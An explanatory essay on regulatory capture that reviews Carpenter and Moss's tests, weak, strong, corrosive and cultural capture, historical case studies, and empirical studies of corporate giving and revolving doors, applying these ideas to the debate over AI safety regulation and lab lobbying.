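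The economists began with 1,397 large companies, 532 of which had charitable foundations. They used tax records to identify the foundations' grants and matched these with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Of the companies, 892 commented at least once, as did 11,002 of the non-profits that received grants.

In a given year, about 1.75 of every 1,000 possible pairs of a company and a non-profit commented on the same rule. The rate was 76% higher when the company had given to the non-profit that year or the year before. This estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so it does not come only from shared interests, such as health charities and drug companies both caring about health rules. Gifts made after the comments showed no such association in the strictest comparison.

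The economists then used software to measure how similar the comments were, comparing the words in each pair and giving more weight to distinctive ones. After a recent gift, a non-profit's comment was more similar to the donor's than was usual for that pair, by about 6% of a standard deviation. That is a small change, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. In a separate test, the economists found no sign that the non-profits were using similar words to argue the opposite case.

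Bertrand and colleagues found that when a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. In those cases, agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company 33% more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. But the study measured the agency's explanation of the rule, not its legal text, so it is stronger evidence that companies gained attention than that they got the rules they wanted.

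The pattern could arise because non-profits change their comments in return for money, or because companies give money to non-profits that already agree with them. The second is less corrupt, but it can still mislead officials who don't know why the supportive groups had the money to speak up. The paper gives examples that look like the first. The Florida branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP received $225,000 from an electricity company, then sent regulators comments copied from the company's lobbying material. Its director later said the branch had understood that the money depended on its support. In Missouri, a coal company stopped funding an NAACP branch that had criticised coal.

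Most corporate charitable giving probably isn't political. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini et al., 2020) estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated, which was still 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees.

### What an AI version would need

Researchers could not simply repeat this study for AI, because it covers only gifts from corporate foundations. It excludes direct gifts from companies and large gifts from executives, which could not be traced. In AI safety, the most important money comes from investors, founders and employees. A researcher would need a dated list of those donors' grants and a record of who owned shares in which lab at the time of each grant.

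The researcher would also need each group's position before and after the money arrived, preferably on particular clauses. For example, a group that wanted audits of every large developer might start accepting a revenue exemption after a lab's employees began to fund it. The researcher would then check whether groups without such donors changed their positions at the same time, perhaps because of new evidence. Counting joint comments would reveal little, since almost every interested group comments on a major AI bill. Similar wording is also a poor guide, because labs and advocates share a technical vocabulary and many former colleagues.

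The study should also include non-profits that oppose regulation. The company in the Florida case wanted weaker rules, and investors who oppose AI rules can fund sympathetic charities as easily as Anthropic's employees can.

Even with good records, a study would cover only a few labs and a few dozen serious bills. A sample that small could reveal a flagrant case like Florida's, but it would probably miss an average effect as small as those in *Hall of Mirrors*.

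### Whether the rules need advocates

Two California bills provide a rough test of Yandle's claim that a rule needs both kinds of supporter. Safety advocates supported both bills. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which the largest companies opposed, and signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Yandle would predict this, but SB 53 was also much milder, which could explain both Anthropic's support and the governor's signature.

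There is less evidence about what would happen if the advocates disappeared. Encode and similar groups help draft bills and find sponsors, so without them fewer bills might reach a vote. But politicians need less moral cover for a rule that voters already want. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC that favours light regulation faces "an electorate that wants AI regulation". Lee thought voters' anger was enough to produce laws against price gouging, and anger over incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could produce AI laws in the same way.

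### When advocates want more safety than the public does

Advocates might also shape rules to serve their own ends. Carpenter and Moss usually write about capture by industry, but they acknowledge that "certain activists" could capture regulation because they value a good such as safety more than the public does.

Suppose each month of government review before a model's release costs the average citizen $10 in delayed benefits. The first month removes a risk that the citizen would pay $30 to avoid, and further months remove risks worth $15, $8, $4 and $2. The citizen would want two months of review, for a net gain of $25. Advocates who care three times as much about safety would want four months. Four months of review would reduce the citizen's net gain to $17, which is still better than no review.

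In a Pew survey cited by the R Street Institute, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25% rated the benefits as high. R Street thinks advocates stoke public fear of AI. Even if they do, it is hard to argue that a modest disclosure law goes against the wishes of a public this concerned.

The survey is less informative about a freeze. Public Citizen promotes an article headed "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately", but people answering a poll do not have to give up anything. Americans also tend to favour stricter regulation in general. In a 2011 Harris poll that Carpenter and Moss cite, 73% wanted it for food safety, 69% for banks and 64% for big business. To find out whether advocates of a freeze want more than the public does, a pollster would have to ask what people would accept in exchange, such as a year's delay in new medicines.

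Advocates may also differ from the public in their beliefs rather than their values. In the example, someone who cared about safety as much as the average citizen but thought the danger was three times as great would also ask for four months. If that person is right about the danger, citizens who knew the facts would choose four months too.

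## What Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture

In a 1975 note on his theory, Stigler told researchers to infer a law's purpose from its effects, especially who gained and who lost, rather than rely on its announced goals. Many economists followed this advice. In 1992, for instance, W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms no longer asked for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of complying as a barrier to newcomers.

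Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit may instead have lasted because the public supported it or because American institutions make any policy hard to change. Viscusi's observation fits all of these explanations equally well.

The economist Roger Noll described the underlying problem in 1989. Every rule moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". A ban on lead paint, for example, helps companies that make other paint, and those companies probably have a trade association. Under Stigler's rule, the ban would look like their work even if they had never asked for it.

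Stigler said it would count against his theory if a well-organised group with a lot to gain lost to a badly organised group with less to gain. But if the well-organised group wins, that doesn't show that its efforts produced the rule. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low" and points out that the public's interest and an industry's interest sometimes coincide.

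### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

The same large firms may win repeatedly without having captured their regulator. Carpenter (2004) argued this in *Protection without Capture*, using a mathematical model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. Researchers had found that large, established companies got faster approvals. Carpenter asked whether they still would if every company had the same political influence and made equally good drugs.

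The regulator in the model does not know how dangerous a new drug is, so it watches the results of trials and keeps revising its estimate. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = µt + σz(t)

where µ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ sets how much the noise matters. Approving the drug pleases patients who want it. But if the drug turns out to hurt people, the regulator loses some of its reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug later does not win that back. Waiting therefore has a value, because more results make the estimate more reliable. The regulator approves the drug once the estimated danger falls below a limit, and it can afford a less strict limit as its uncertainty shrinks.

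The regulator also knows that some companies are more careful than others, and it learns how careful each one is from its earlier drugs. A company with a long record therefore starts with an advantage, even if it is no more careful than a newcomer.

Suppose the regulator's uncertainty about a newcomer's drug starts at 2, with half of it due to the drug and half to the unknown company. In Carpenter's model, nine previous approvals would cut the company's half from 1 to 0.1, so an established company's drug would start at 1.1. With suitable units, uncertainty after t years of trials is 1 ÷ (1/starting uncertainty + t). If, to simplify, the regulator approves a promising drug when uncertainty falls to 0.5, the newcomer waits 18 months and the established company about 13. Because of this advantage, a company whose safety record is slightly worse than average may still get faster approval than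 one the regulator has never dealt with.

Large companies also tend to be first to treat a disease, which helps them because patients with no treatment press the regulator hardest. Suppose a disease has 100,000 patients, and the first drug helps 60,000 of them, who then stop lobbying. A second drug that would help 90% of patients is better, but it offers something new to only 36,000 people (90% of the remaining 40,000), so the regulator has less reason to hurry.

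Carpenter's explanation makes some predictions that capture theory does not. Large companies' advantage should shrink, and perhaps disappear, once researchers account for how many drugs each company has submitted before. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients, rather than companies, have organised. Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson, which found faster approvals for companies that had submitted more applications. But the study also found faster approvals for companies with more employees, and capture theory would predict that too.

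The model does not rule out capture at the FDA. It also takes the supply of applications as given, although a strict regulator discourages some companies from applying. Carpenter even finds that political influence would add to the advantage of being first. He concludes only that evidence of an advantage is "quite insufficient" to establish capture. The same problem would arise if a government agency reviewed AI models before release. It might approve an established lab's model sooner because it knew the lab better. Carpenter and Carson Ezell have since written about this kind of regulation for frontier AI.

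### The definition, term by term

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers both the law and how officials apply it. An industry must turn regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", so one favour is not enough, but nobody has agreed on how many would be. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, Cary Coglianese asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection would count.

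The hardest term to define is the public interest. Some people measure it by what voters and their representatives repeatedly choose, and others by adding up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss accept either method as long as the critic's account is "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. A critic who defined the public interest as whatever the industry opposes would fail this requirement. The critic must also describe the rule that would exist without capture, which the law professor David Freeman Engstrom calls "no mean feat" in *Corralling Capture*.

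In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency has departed from its instructions, but it doesn't help when an industry got the law it wanted in the first place, as Stigler thought the railroads had with limits on trucks.

The definition also requires intent. An industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, because officials made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit the industry. A motive is therefore not enough for Carpenter and Moss, who quote a character of the crime novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." They want evidence that the industry sought the change and acted to get it.

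Carpenter and Moss are less clear about what the industry must intend. In one place they write that firms must "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. On a strict reading, any company that sincerely believed its favoured rule was good for everyone would be innocent of capture, and proof that Amodei means what he says would end the case against Anthropic. Elsewhere they require only intent "in pursuit of this policy shift", so wanting the change would be enough. The looser reading is more useful, because a sincere company can distort a rule as badly as a cynical one.

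Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" partly as shorthand. A trade union could also capture regulation, but they concentrate on business because of its special position. The whole industry doesn't have to take part, either. A few large firms could capture a rule at the expense of smaller ones, which is what accelerationists accuse the frontier labs of trying to do.

### Three tests

Carpenter and Moss turn the definition into three things that a critic must show:

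1. An account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose an agency used to inspect every chemical plant once a year and now does so every three years. A critic says an inspection costs $20,000 and prevents $50,000 in damage on average. The claim passes the first test because someone could check whether plants that get fewer inspections have more accidents. If the figures are right, the change passes the second test because it saves the companies trouble and leaves the public worse off.

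To pass the third, the critic has to connect the companies to the change. They may have lobbied for it, but Coglianese points out that influence, unlike lobbying, is not visible. Influence means that the agency did something it would not otherwise have done. If the legislature had already cut the inspection budget by two-thirds to save money, the agency would probably have made the same change without any lobbying, so the critic would not have found capture, even though the policy was bad and the industry liked it.

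### Weak and strong capture

Capture that passes all three tests may still do little harm. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call it weak if the public is better off with the captured rule than with no rule, and strong if it is not. They express the difference as a formula. B stands for the rule's benefits, K for its costs, and C for what capture takes away from the benefits or adds to the costs. The Greek letter η (eta) is the smallest net benefit that would make the rule worth having. Capture is strong when

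B − K − C < η

Suppose η is zero and a rule has benefits of $100 million a year and costs of $60 million. Without capture, the rule would be worth $40 million a year. If capture costs $15 million, the public still gains $25 million, so capture is weak. If it costs $50 million, the public is $10 million worse off than with no rule, so capture is strong.

η is not always zero. If the government could use the same staff for something worth $30 million a year, it might set η at 30, and the $15 million loss would already make capture strong. The formula also assumes that the rule was worth having before the industry interfered. A rule with costs of $120 million and benefits of $100 million is a bad rule, and removing the industry's influence wouldn't save it.

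Moss and Carpenter separate this distinction from the one between pervasive and limited capture, which concerns only the size of C. The last two rows of the table show why the two distinctions do not always coincide.

| Benefits (B) | Costs (K) | Loss to capture (C) | What the public keeps | Capture, if η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 15 | 25 | Weak |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 | Strong |
| 500 | 100 | 300 | 100 | Weak |
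| 65 | 60 | 10 | −5 | Strong |

In the third row, capture destroys three-quarters of a very valuable rule's net benefit, but the public still has good reason to keep the rule. In the fourth, a small distortion ruins a rule that was barely worth having. Capture would be weak even if an industry got a rule written entirely for its own benefit, as long as the public came out ahead. Moss and Carpenter expect pervasive capture usually to be strong and limited capture usually to be weak, but the link is far from perfect.

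Strong capture and pervasive capture are easy to confuse. In his ProMarket essay, Carpenter describes strong capture as policy that industry in effect writes and carries out, which is closer to what he and Moss had called pervasive capture. The difference matters in an argument about repeal, because showing that a company wrote most of a law does not show that the public would be better off without it.

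### Corrosive capture

Stigler described industries that acquire regulation. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens a rule, gets rid of it, or persuades officials not to enforce it. The industry gains by avoiding costs, whereas in entry-barrier capture it gains by keeping competitors out.

Carpenter and Moss's main example is American banking. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) describes how one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had already helped Citibank in a dispute over credit cards. Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued the bank in 1992, claiming that its late fees broke state law. While the case was in the courts, the agency proposed a rule that counted late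 fees as interest. Federal law let a bank follow the interest rules of the state where its card business was based, and Citibank's was in South Dakota, which regulated it lightly. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and she lost.

In 2003 the agency proposed to override more state law and received over 2,700 comments. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the proposal. The agency made some changes but kept the central idea.

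Kwak doubts that this meets the editors' definition of corrosion, though it appears to. A bank that has to follow fifty sets of rules on fees may charge more for credit, so an official could reasonably have thought that a single set was better for the public. Kwak also accepts that a bad outcome doesn't prove that a policy was bad given what officials could have known, even though the financial crisis that began in 2007 makes much of the period's deregulation look foolish.

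It can also be hard to tell whether an industry has benefited. Coglianese imagines one that persuades a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the original plan but worse off than with no regulation. If the original plan would have cost far more than it was worth, the lobbying may have helped the public too. A charge of corrosive capture therefore depends heavily on the first test, because the critic needs to know how strict the rule should have been.

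### Cultural capture

Cultural capture describes how an industry influences regulators rather than the result, so the same banking rules could be an example of both corrosive and cultural capture. Kwak asked why regulators sided with the banks so often when there was little sign of bribery. He argues that officials are influenced by the people they identify with, look up to and know personally. He quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who thought regulators who spent their time with bankers came to believe that "what's good for Wall Street is good for America".

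If an official believed this, they could relax the rules with a clear conscience. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, let large investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital, which allowed them to borrow more. In return, it received new powers to oversee the banks, but it hardly used them.

It is hard to prove that officials' beliefs came from the industry. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the difficulty was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes to critics that evidence is hard to find because nobody collects data on regulators' social lives. Engstrom is more sceptical and thinks cultural capture starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which some arguments win and others lose.

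Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty. They would count a change in officials' beliefs as capture only if firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and the public suffered. They also expect cultural capture to lead to deregulation more often than to barriers to entry, because all the firms in an industry can agree to ask for lower costs, while a barrier helps some of them and hurts others. If the labs and their allies had persuaded officials to fear AI, and the result was a rule that kept out start-ups, that would be the less likely kind of cultural capture.

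### How much proof is enough

Tests this strict may miss real capture, because companies rarely write down that they want a rule that harms the public, and a conversation over dinner leaves no record. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and suspects that no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out of the market for decades, but they concede that proof of the airlines' part in the policy "remains elusive". Lodge (2014), in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, is much friendlier to their book but also says that the definition sets a high barrier.

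Wallach adds that the book's contributors apply the strict standard mainly to old claims about barriers to entry and are more relaxed about newer kinds of capture. His examples include a chapter by Susan Webb Yackee that infers capture from an industry's heavy and successful involvement in rule-making, without saying what the public interest required. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it does not undermine the tests, which Carpenter and Moss say should apply to every kind of capture.

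The third test can exclude cases like the recent approval of Elevidys, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), the drug missed the main goals of its final-stage trial, and FDA reviewers found "no satisfactory data" that it worked for patients of all ages or for those who could not walk. An FDA official approved it anyway. The agency later narrowed the approval and added a warning after two teenagers died. There is a good case that the approval failed the public, and some observers see the influence of industry. But to pass the third test, they would have to show that the company's actions swayed the official. Patients' families might have swayed the official instead, and in Carpenter's model, patients without a treatment are the people a neutral regulator most wants to satisfy.

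Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their standard may miss some capture, but argue that over-diagnosis is "far more common". In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), Yackee found some support for this. She gave interest groups that had taken part in 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents the same definition of capture, then asked whether the process had been captured. Groups involved in the same decision disagreed, and those that did not get what they wanted were more likely to say yes.

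When two groups disagree about whether a decision reflects capture, at least one must be wrong, but Yackee's result doesn't show which. The losers may have seen capture that wasn't there, or the winners may have overlooked capture that benefited them. The result is good evidence that accusations of capture are unreliable, but weaker evidence that most are false.

Researchers can also find signs of capture even when no company admits to it. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviews recent studies and concludes that their findings are "consistent with regulatory capture" that reduces support for strict rules and enforcement. This is stronger evidence than an anecdote, but Carpenter and Moss want researchers to show more than consistency with capture.

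The right standard of proof depends on what people will do with the verdict. Suppose an industry likes 100 rules and has captured 20 of them. A critic who follows Stigler will call all 100 captured and be wrong about 80. A critic who insists on documents might prove 5 cases, make no false accusations and miss the other 15. The first critic could destroy many good rules if accusations lead to repeal, but the second critic's failure to identify captured rules does more harm if accusations lead only to investigations.

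Carpenter and Moss compare a charge of capture to a murder inquiry. A son who argued bitterly with his father days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, but the argument alone would not convict him. Likewise, a charge that passes only the first two tests deserves further investigation, and failing the third does not clear the industry. Outsiders often cannot investigate further because they lack access to the records. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed giving the job to inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Carpenter likes the idea because inspectors general have the powers to trace an industry's influence, but he worries that they are already too busy.

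## How often capture has been found

Few accusations of capture have led to a detailed investigation. Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book contains several such investigations, which the editors used to judge how common capture is. Other researchers have looked for industry influence in large sets of records, such as public comments on rules and officials' career histories.

### Radio in 1927

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the new American agency that licensed radio stations, decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. More frequencies would have made room for more stations, so the decision protected existing broadcasters from competition. The economist Thomas Hazlett and others later presented the decision as a classic case of capture.

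Wallach recounts that Hazlett had relied heavily on one source, *Radio Broadcast*. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record to see who had asked for what, and found that many other groups had opposed expansion. Engineers feared interference from new channels, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want commercial stations to take more of the airwaves. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), the introduction to this part of the book, adds that listeners supported the commission too. Moss and Carpenter call the evidence of capture "essentially zero".

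A later historical essay in ProMarket accepts this account. It also blames the economist Ronald Coase for the mistaken charge of capture, although Carpenter and Moss say that Coase's paper on broadcasting did not make that charge.

The study is good evidence that the incumbents did not cause the decision, which is enough to refute the charge. It is weaker evidence that the decision served the public. People who might have started stations on the new frequencies had little say because most were not yet in the business. Hazlett also doubts that the country needed the commission. According to the Hoover Institution's description of a later book of his, he argues that the Commerce Department had already found a way to recognise stations' property rights in the early 1920s.

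### Mines and oil rigs

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration saw the disaster as part of a pattern in which mining companies dominate the agency, so it neglects prevention until an accident forces it to be strict for a while.

Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, offer an explanation other than capture for lenient regulation. Agency staff answer to political appointees, who answer to elected politicians, and each level adjusts when the goals of those above it change. Gordon and Hafer's statistical analysis of mine safety enforcement found that political appointees influenced what regulators did beyond any influence of the industry. Enforcement also became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. They describe the lenient periods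 as "electorally sanctioned pro-business government".

Suppose inspectors impose $10 million a year in fines under one party, $7 million under the other, and $12 million in the year after a disaster. If mining companies controlled the agency, fines should stay near $7 million whoever won the election. The variation shows that other people have influence too. But capture is still possible in the $7 million years, because the companies may have helped to elect the politicians who appointed lenient officials. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture could cover that, though they think deregulation that voters have approved is less likely to count.

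Wallach suspects that many observers will find this distinction too fine, but it affects the remedy. More upright officials might fix a captured agency, but they would not change one that was doing what the elected government wanted.

In April 2010, a fire on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. The roughly 1,600-person Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling and also collected the government's royalties from it. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, writes that at first glance the agency was "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history". The agency's record included bribery, excessive gifts, and drug use and sexual misconduct involving its employees and people from the industry. Downsizing Government's *MMS Captured by Industry* (2010), citing the Washington Post, reported that officials thought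 of themselves as the industry's "partners" and that the industry often wrote the agency's rules.

Carrigan examined the agency's history to see whether these relationships explained why it put production first. He found that there was a broad public consensus in favour of more drilling and that elected politicians had given the agency aims that could conflict. The agency was doing what those politicians had asked when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been off limits. Whitehouse and Leach, in *Afterword*, quote him calling the misconduct "clearly wrong" and conceding that it can be a sign of a captured agency.

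Carrigan's explanation accounts for the amount of drilling better than for its safety. Voters who wanted more oil did not necessarily want oil companies to write their own safety rules, so capture is more likely to be found in those rules than in the decision to open new areas.

The diagnosis matters because the government abolished the agency and replaced it. Carrigan warns in *Reform in Real Time* that a dramatic response to a disaster can be merely symbolic and leave the public wrongly believing that the underlying problems are gone. If the agency had put production first because politicians wanted it to, a replacement with the same instructions might do so too.

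### Medicines and airlines

Carpenter wrote the book's chapter on drug approval, *Corrosive Capture?* (2014). His model of a neutral FDA and the agency's history both count against the idea that drug companies acquired the agency to keep out competitors. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he pointed out that the industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the powers the FDA gained.

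Carpenter takes corrosive capture more seriously than entry-barrier capture. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. In Wallach's summary, Carpenter argues that this dependence has allowed the industry's political organisations "to shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", which has led to hurried and lax reviews. In his ProMarket essay, Carpenter gives the FDA's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. The FDA can therefore be a plausible example of a milder, corrosive kind of capture even though it is a poor example of entry-barrier capture.

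There is good evidence that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the case closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's tests, harmed the public. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Susan Dudley recalls that flights between states cost much more per passenger mile than flights within a single state, which the board did not regulate. This comparison is better than most in this literature because the unregulated flights give some idea of what the others would have cost without the board. Dudley adds that deregulating airlines and several other industries has benefited consumers and society by tens of billions of dollars a year.

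Officials at the time also accused the board of capture. Donald Baker, of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had "generally exercised the discretion in favor of the people" they regulated. But Baker was arguing for a change in the law, and he described a general pattern rather than documenting what the airlines had done. In Carpenter and Moss's strongest case, the evidence of harm is much stronger than the evidence that the industry caused it.

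### What the editors concluded

Moss and Carpenter based their conclusions on the book's studies and on earlier research. They make separate claims about how severe capture is and which direction it takes:

- Credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture "is difficult to find", and they suspect that both are "quite rare".
- Most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are subject to some undue influence and so are weakly captured.
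- Industry pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure to expand it.

These are judgements; nobody has measured a rate by counting the captured agencies in a random sample. The cases are mostly American, and the book lists them under the heading "Misdiagnosing Capture and Case Studies of Regulatory Success". Editors looking for mistaken accusations and successful agencies will tend to find less capture than there is. But several of the agencies were included because people had accused them of capture, and such agencies are presumably more captured than average.

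A handful of cases would be too few to show how common strong capture is, even if the editors had chosen them at random. Lancieri and colleagues count 117 federal agencies in 2019. If 30% of them were strongly captured, a random sample of five would still contain no strongly captured agency about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

The editors' strict tests can miss real cases, so capture could be hard to find but not rare. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that society has not agreed on how to measure capture or what its warning signs are.

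The claim about the direction of industry pressure is better supported, because companies often fight regulation openly. But lobbying for looser rules is not by itself corrosive capture.

### Comments and careers

Large datasets are better suited to finding small but widespread effects. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 American federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its proposed and final versions. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the comments.

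This is evidence of influence, but businesses may have won because they had better information or arguments. Susan Webb Yackee's chapter in the 2014 book, on Transportation Department rules from 2002 to 2005, has the same problem, according to Wallach. Her data would look the same if businesses had won the argument legitimately. Yackee also found that comments from state and local officials could counterbalance business influence.

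In *Regulatory capture and quality*, Tai (2016) uses a mathematical model to show why some influence may be worth tolerating. An industry can spend money on favours that only make an official more sympathetic, or on research that also gives the official useful information. If officials were impossible to sway, the industry would have less reason to pay for the research. A legislature may therefore do best to appoint an official who starts out more hostile to the industry than the legislature is, but whom good information can win over. Tai illustrates the model with two rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The model shows that influence can help the public, but not how often it does.

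Other studies follow officials who leave to work for the industries they regulated. An official who hopes for such a job might go easy on possible employers, or might be tough to demonstrate valuable skills. DeHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested both possibilities using the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. The evidence mostly favoured the second explanation, as lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had enforced the law more aggressively.

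In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality.

The difference may come from what each employer values. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to build a strong case, and it gains clients when enforcement is tough. A firm that seeks patents benefits directly when an examiner grants them. If this is right, the number of officials who move to industry is a poor measure of capture unless researchers also know what the officials could do to please their future employers.

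A more recent study, *Closing the Revolving Door* by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, uses an American ethics law that restricts what officials may do after leaving government if their basic salary exceeds a threshold. The study found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold, which suggests that some officials gave up pay to avoid the restrictions. These officials also issued fewer rules, and rules that cost companies less. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of officials who leave with those who stay, because keeping a salary below the threshold is a sign that an official cares about future jobs.

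This work and the earlier study of corporate gifts to charities support the claim that weak capture is common more convincingly than the book's case studies could. They provide much less evidence about strong capture, because none of these studies measured what the public would lose if the agency disappeared. A patent office that favours some applicants may still be far better than no patent office. The studies also mostly don't show that companies intended to influence officials, since an official may favour a company in the hope of a job that nobody has offered.

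### Peltzman and Wallach

In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman looks back at Stigler's theory after fifty years and defends only part of it. He concedes that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. But he thinks that once an agency exists, the industry "will inevitably play a prominent role" in what the agency does.

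He also says that soon after Stigler's article, economists abandoned the strongest version of capture theory for theories in which several interests compete and negotiate. If so, Carpenter and Moss were partly arguing against a view that specialists no longer held, though many people outside the field still did. Peltzman defends a view fairly close to what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

His own experience shows how quickly an industry's power can fade. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to let railroads and trucking companies compete more freely. The leader of the House Republicans, Gerald Ford, summoned everyone involved and told them to drop it. Most House members had a few truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, and the lobbying had frightened many members. A few years later, as president, Ford told his advisers to make the same reform their highest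 priority. By 1980 Congress had enacted every item in the 1971 plan.

Peltzman thinks the circumstances had changed more than the man. Inflation had made falling transport prices politically valuable, and the government was losing billions of dollars on bankrupt railroads. A researcher who studied trucking only in 1971 would have found the industry firmly in control of policy, but a decade later that control was gone. Any estimate of how common capture is therefore depends on the period studied.

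Wallach also criticises the book's chapter on public health agencies, in which the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar treats the FDA's long effort to regulate tobacco as a victory over the industry. Cuéllar finds it difficult to believe that Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, wanted this outcome. Wallach replies that the company lobbied aggressively in the 2000s for FDA regulation, which Congress authorised in 2009, and that rules discouraging new competitors would have suited it.

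Wallach's story doesn't prove capture. Philip Morris may have wanted predictable rules for other reasons, and the law may have been good for public health even if it also protected the company. But the omission is a problem for a book that suggests entry-barrier capture has become less common, because a contributor looking for regulatory success may have passed over one of the better recent candidates for such capture.

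Wallach also thinks the book has a political purpose. He writes that capture theory lets people present "accusations of bad faith" as neutral science, a passage that Democracy Journal's *Getting Regulation Right* (2015) highlights. The older theory helped the case for deregulation, and he expects the newer one to help the case for more regulation. The project's origins give this view some support. By its own account, it began after officials working on financial reform asked scholars how to protect new agencies from capture, so the contributors had a reason to hope that prevention works. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't weaken findings that others can verify, such as who opposed more radio frequencies in 1927.

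He also complains that the book ignores Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's 1985 history of deregulation. They found that the heads of several supposedly captured commissions came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves, while the industries gave way with what Wallach calls "surprising passivity". The omission may have hurt Carpenter and Moss's own case, because airlines and trucking companies should have resisted more if they had really controlled their regulators.

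### Where capture appears stronger

The evidence on what makes capture worse comes mainly from theory and from comparisons of a few agencies. The suspected causes also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. Banking rules, for instance, are complicated, attract little public attention, and depend on information from banks.

Some of the best evidence concerns public attention. Moss and Mary Oey studied three laws on which poorly organised groups had beaten well-organised ones, and found that alarming press stories came before major progress on each. For example, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste cleanup in 1980, after national reports about contamination at Love Canal and despite fierce opposition from the chemical industry. In another study, Moss and two co-authors found that early twentieth-century legislators were more likely to depart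 from their usual voting patterns after an investigative article on the issue.

Attention may not help much if people cannot follow the argument. After the 2008 crisis, the finance professor Anat Admati wrote a book with Martin Hellwig to explain bank regulation to ordinary readers. It received a lot of praise, but Admati writes in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that it had limited effect on policy.

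Technical complexity gives companies an advantage even when officials are honest. Pagliari (2012) explains in *Making Good Financial Regulation* that financial regulators must stay close to the firms they oversee to keep up with fast-changing markets, but this closeness gives the firms a chance to influence them. In the book's foreword, Robert Jenkins, who chaired a trade association for British investment firms in 2008, recalls watching bankers visit Downing Street that year. They were advising the government on a crisis they had largely caused, and at first officials heard from almost nobody else.

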